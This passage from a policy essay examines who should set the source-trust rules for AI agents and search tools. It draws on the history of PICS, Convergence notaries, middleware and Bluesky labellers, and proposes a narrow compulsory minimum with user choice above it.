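The law professor Lawrence Lessig thought PICS was worse than the censorship law it was meant to replace. In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (1997), he pointed out that a parent could apply a PICS filter at home, but an employer, a library, an internet provider or a whole country could apply the same filter to everyone on its network. People further down the network might never know the filter was there. In *What Things Regulate Speech* (1998), he called the standard "doubly neutral", because it favoured no set of values and no person to impose them.

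Lessig preferred a narrow law requiring sites with sexual material unsuitable for children to check visitors' ages, using cheap digital certificates that didn't reveal visitors' names. The law would burden those sites, and Lessig conceded that the courts might still reject it, but an age check would be hard to adapt to block political news.

Resnick replied that governments could already block a list of addresses without PICS, and that the standard mainly helped individuals, who could now combine labels and filters from different suppliers. He conceded that making controls easier would lead to more controls overall, and that without PICS a government would have found it difficult to require filtering based on private organisations' labels. Few websites ever carried PICS labels, and W3C replaced the standard in 2009, so neither side's prediction was properly tested.

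Lessig's objection applies to certificates for information sources. A format that lets one person's agent refuse uncertified health sites also lets a ministry make every agent in the country refuse uncertified newspapers.

### Why browsers rejected user-chosen notaries

Marlinspike made a similar proposal for website security in *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity*, published in April 2011, a few months before the DigiNotar break-in. He argued that the web lacked "trust agility", by which he meant that users should decide whom to trust and be able to change their minds at any time. Users could delete a large certificate authority from their browsers, but many secure sites would then stop working, so the authority had little reason to keep earning their trust.

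His software, Convergence, replaced certificate authorities with "notaries", servers that the user picks. When the browser received a site's certificate, it asked several notaries which certificate they saw for that site. An attacker on a café's network could show a customer a false certificate, but distant notaries would still see the real one. The software built on a 2008 project from Carnegie Mellon University (Willis, *Convergence*, 2011). The Register (2011) reported that the security company Qualys had agreed to run two notaries.

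Google's Adam Langley liked the idea of Convergence but didn't want it in Chrome. In *Why not Convergence?* (ImperialViolet, 2011), he estimated that 99.99% of Chrome users would never change the default notaries. Those notaries would then handle nearly all the traffic, and Chrome would stop working if they failed, so Google would end up running them. Browsers would then have to contact Google to check certificates, which would be bad for privacy. Convergence also had no good way to handle companies' internal servers or the login pages of hotel Wi-Fi. Langley did not object in principle to an optional extension.

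A choice that almost nobody used could therefore have given Google more power than it had before. If agents download source lists in advance, the lists avoid the technical problems Langley described, but his point about defaults still fully applies to them.

### Middleware and Bluesky

In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter and rank content on large platforms according to each user's choice. Fukuyama had already called for services that would rate specialised products and advisers online or "otherwise vouch for" them, in a 1996 article quoted in Resnick's FAQ. Middleware would weaken the platforms' control over political debate without giving that control to governments. But the platforms would have to open their systems to middleware providers, and the providers would need a way to earn money.

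The social network Bluesky has tried something close to this since 2024. Anyone can run a "labeller", a service that marks posts or accounts with labels such as "rude" or "misleading". Users subscribe to the labellers they like and decide whether each label should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. Bluesky's app includes the company's own moderation service, and users can add others but can't remove it. People who object to it can use a different app on the same network.

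Bluesky had 41.41 million users at the end of 2025 (Bluesky, 2026). *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company's own service covers new users automatically, while independent labellers reach only people who subscribe, which probably keeps their audiences small. Funding for independent labellers is also short. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* offered $10,000 in grants of $500, enough for 20 labellers, and had stopped accepting applications by 2025.

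Bluesky's system for verifying accounts shows a similar imbalance. Bluesky chooses which outside organisations may verify accounts, and it still does most of the verification itself. By the end of 2025, it had verified 3,567 accounts, while 21 outside organisations had verified 777.

### What users can set in 2026

People already choose between collections of sources when they choose an AI product, though few probably think of it that way. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that only 24 of the 100 domains that OpenAI's search cited most were also in the top 100 for Google's AI Overviews. OpenAI's search favoured encyclopedias and news agencies, while Google's summaries drew more on Facebook, Quora and Reddit.

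Most products offer much less control than the six rules above would need.

| Setting | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Preferred Sources | The user | Shows more of the chosen sites in Top Stories and labels their links in AI answers |
| Written instructions in a chatbot | The user | Ask the model to favour or avoid certain sources |
| Site preferences in Kagi, a paid search engine | The user | Block, lower, raise or pin a website in search results |
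| Domain filters in OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer tools | The business that builds the agent | Limit which domains the agent can search |
| Anthropic's organisation-wide filters | An administrator | Limit domains for the whole organisation, and its developers can only narrow the list further |

Preferred Sources has by far the largest potential audience. Google announced a wider release in December 2025 (Stein and Zaidi, 2025, *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*) and added the labels to AI answers in May 2026. By then people had chosen more than 345,000 sources, up from roughly 90,000 at the global launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search*. That figure is a count of websites, so it doesn't show how many people have changed the setting. It may also include many sites picked by the small publishers who run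 them.

Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* reports that people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source. People presumably choose sites they already like to visit, so this figure is weak evidence that labelling a source as preferred increases clicks. The announcement also includes no promise that the AI will rely more on those sources when it writes an answer. Someone who prefers a medical journal may still get an answer based on a supplement shop's website, with a labelled link to the journal underneath.

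Einarsson and colleagues note that few mainstream systems let users restrict domains before asking a question, and that nobody has yet tested how such controls would affect users' trust or checking habits.

### Whether people would use the choice, and use it well

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that AI Mode has over a billion monthly users. If Langley's 99.99% applied to them, only about 100,000 would set their own policy. The real number could be much higher, because choosing a favourite newspaper is far easier than choosing a security server. But the robo-adviser research suggests that most people will keep the policy they are given.

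Asking people to choose a policy during setup may help. After EU law required Apple to show iPhone users a list of browsers in 2024, Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones in Germany roughly doubled, though from a small base. An agent could offer four or five policies from different organisations, in random order, with none selected in advance. Many people would still pick the most familiar name, so the best-known organisations would hold more power than the others.

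Users may also lack the knowledge to choose sources. Someone who can't judge a paper on blood thinners can't easily judge a list of journals. Ready-made policies reduce this problem, since it is easier to decide whether to trust a pharmacists' association than to assess every site it recommends. An agent could also show what a policy would change, for instance by rerunning the user's last 50 questions and displaying the answers that differ. For the most serious questions, people can learn simple habits. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) recommends opening at least two primary sources behind any AI answer before making a health, financial, legal or civic decision.

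Some people will choose sources that confirm what they already believe. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, which people can leave once they see the information they were missing, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust the other side. Someone in an echo chamber may treat an opposing article as the kind of lie their leaders warned them about, and trust those leaders more.

A user-set policy can create a bubble or an echo chamber. A user who lists four favourite newspapers builds a bubble, which a rule requiring outlets with different outlooks would largely fix. A user who blocks every mainstream outlet has an agent that enforces an echo chamber on every question, including medical ones where politics has no bearing. The agent could add a line such as "six outlets you exclude report the opposite", which respects the user's choice and shows what they are missing. This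 may not persuade anyone. Nguyen thinks people leave echo chambers mainly by coming to trust someone outside, and gives the example of Derek Black, who grew up in a white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student repeatedly invited him to dinner.

This is a serious weakness of user choice, but a compulsory list would probably do no better with the same people. If it excluded the outlets they trust, they would take that as proof that the authorities were hiding something.

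### When someone else sets the policy

The "user" who sets an agent's rules is often not the person who reads its answers. Resnick and Miller expected this and wrote of a "supervisor", who could be a parent, an employer or a government. Parents have good reasons to limit what a young child's agent reads, and a hospital may reasonably require its staff's agents to use approved drug references.

The blocking software of the 1990s shows how this power can go wrong. Vendors treated their blocklists as trade secrets, so parents couldn't see which sites were blocked. Lessig describes programs that blocked sites about AIDS and gay rights, vegetarian pages that the software associated with animal rights, and sites that criticised the software itself. Schools, companies and public libraries then installed the same programs, so lists sold to protect children also limited what adults could read.

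An agent can leave out a blocked source without any sign, so it should tell the person it is answering who set its policy and when a rule has removed something relevant. If a warehouse worker asks a company agent about joining a union and the employer has blocked every union's website, the worker needs to know about the block before relying on the answer. An employer's policy should apply only to work accounts. There is a good case for keeping some health and abuse-support sites available to teenagers whatever a parent chooses, though people will disagree about which ones.

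### A shared minimum with choice above it

Letting users choose which sources their agents trust is easiest to defend when mistakes harm only the users themselves. Someone who trusts a bad restaurant guide gets a bad dinner. But an agent that accepts a false claim can also email a school to accuse a teacher, warn a whole neighbourhood about an honest shop, or change an elderly parent's prescription. These mistakes harm people who never agreed to the user's trust policy.

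A mixed arrangement gives each kind of decision to a different party:

| Part of the policy | Who decides | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum protection against fraud and physical danger, such as hijacked sites and fake pharmacies | The law sets the categories, and an independent body lists the sites | Nothing, though the user can still open a listed page after a warning |
| Evidence needed before an agent acts on other people | The law, or the school, bank or pharmacy that receives the request | The user can only make the rules stricter |
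| Judgments about reliability | Several competing certifiers | The user picks one or more, or none |
| Everything else | The user | Anything |

Suppose an agent reads on a blog that a teacher has a criminal record. It may tell the user about the blog if the user's policy allows that. Before writing to the school, it would need stronger evidence, such as a court record that clearly refers to the same person, and the user would have to approve the message. A user who trusts the blog completely could still write to the school personally and take responsibility for it.

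Browsers already have a minimum of this kind. Google's Safe Browsing service keeps a list of phishing and malware sites, and Chrome and Firefox warn people before opening them. It works fairly well because people of all political views want protection from thieves. But one company maintains the list, and if agents adopted the same arrangement, a developer would decide which sources its competitors' agents could use. A government ministry would be a worse choice, since it could list its critics. Both problems would be limited if legislators defined narrow categories in public, a body independent of ministers and developers decided which sites fit them, and courts heard appeals.

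A compulsory minimum can also grow. Bluesky runs separate labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national demands, and users who connect from those countries can't change the settings. These labellers have applied few labels so far. Singh and colleagues counted 68 from the German service, 31 from the Turkish one, 16 from the Brazilian one and none from the other two, while Bluesky's main service applied over 18 million in 2025. But once a compulsory layer exists, a government only needs to ask for another entry. Gizmodo reported that when Bluesky restricted accounts in Turkey under official pressure in 2025, people could still see them through other apps. If the law bound every agent to the same minimum, users couldn't avoid a restriction by switching to another app.

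"Danger" is the word most likely to be interpreted too broadly. A list that begins with fake pharmacies could expand to bad medical advice, then to criticism of a vaccination campaign, and each step would look small. Lessig's preference for narrow tools suggests limiting the format for the minimum to a few codes, such as "hijacked", "impersonates another site" and "sells counterfeit medicine", with no field for reliability or political outlook. A government that wanted to block a newspaper would then have to either apply one of those codes falsely, which the newspaper could prove in court, or openly change both the law and the software. Each category could also expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it.

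The compulsory part needs to be more accurate than anything users can switch off. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's main service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In a separate random sample of 1,000, they judged 4.5 times as many posts harmful as the service had. These figures are rough, because the researchers did the judging themselves and some of the labels are matters of taste. A Bluesky user who disagrees with many of these labels can tell the app to ignore them, but a compulsory list of 10,000 websites with the same precision would wrongly block about 1,630 of them for everyone.
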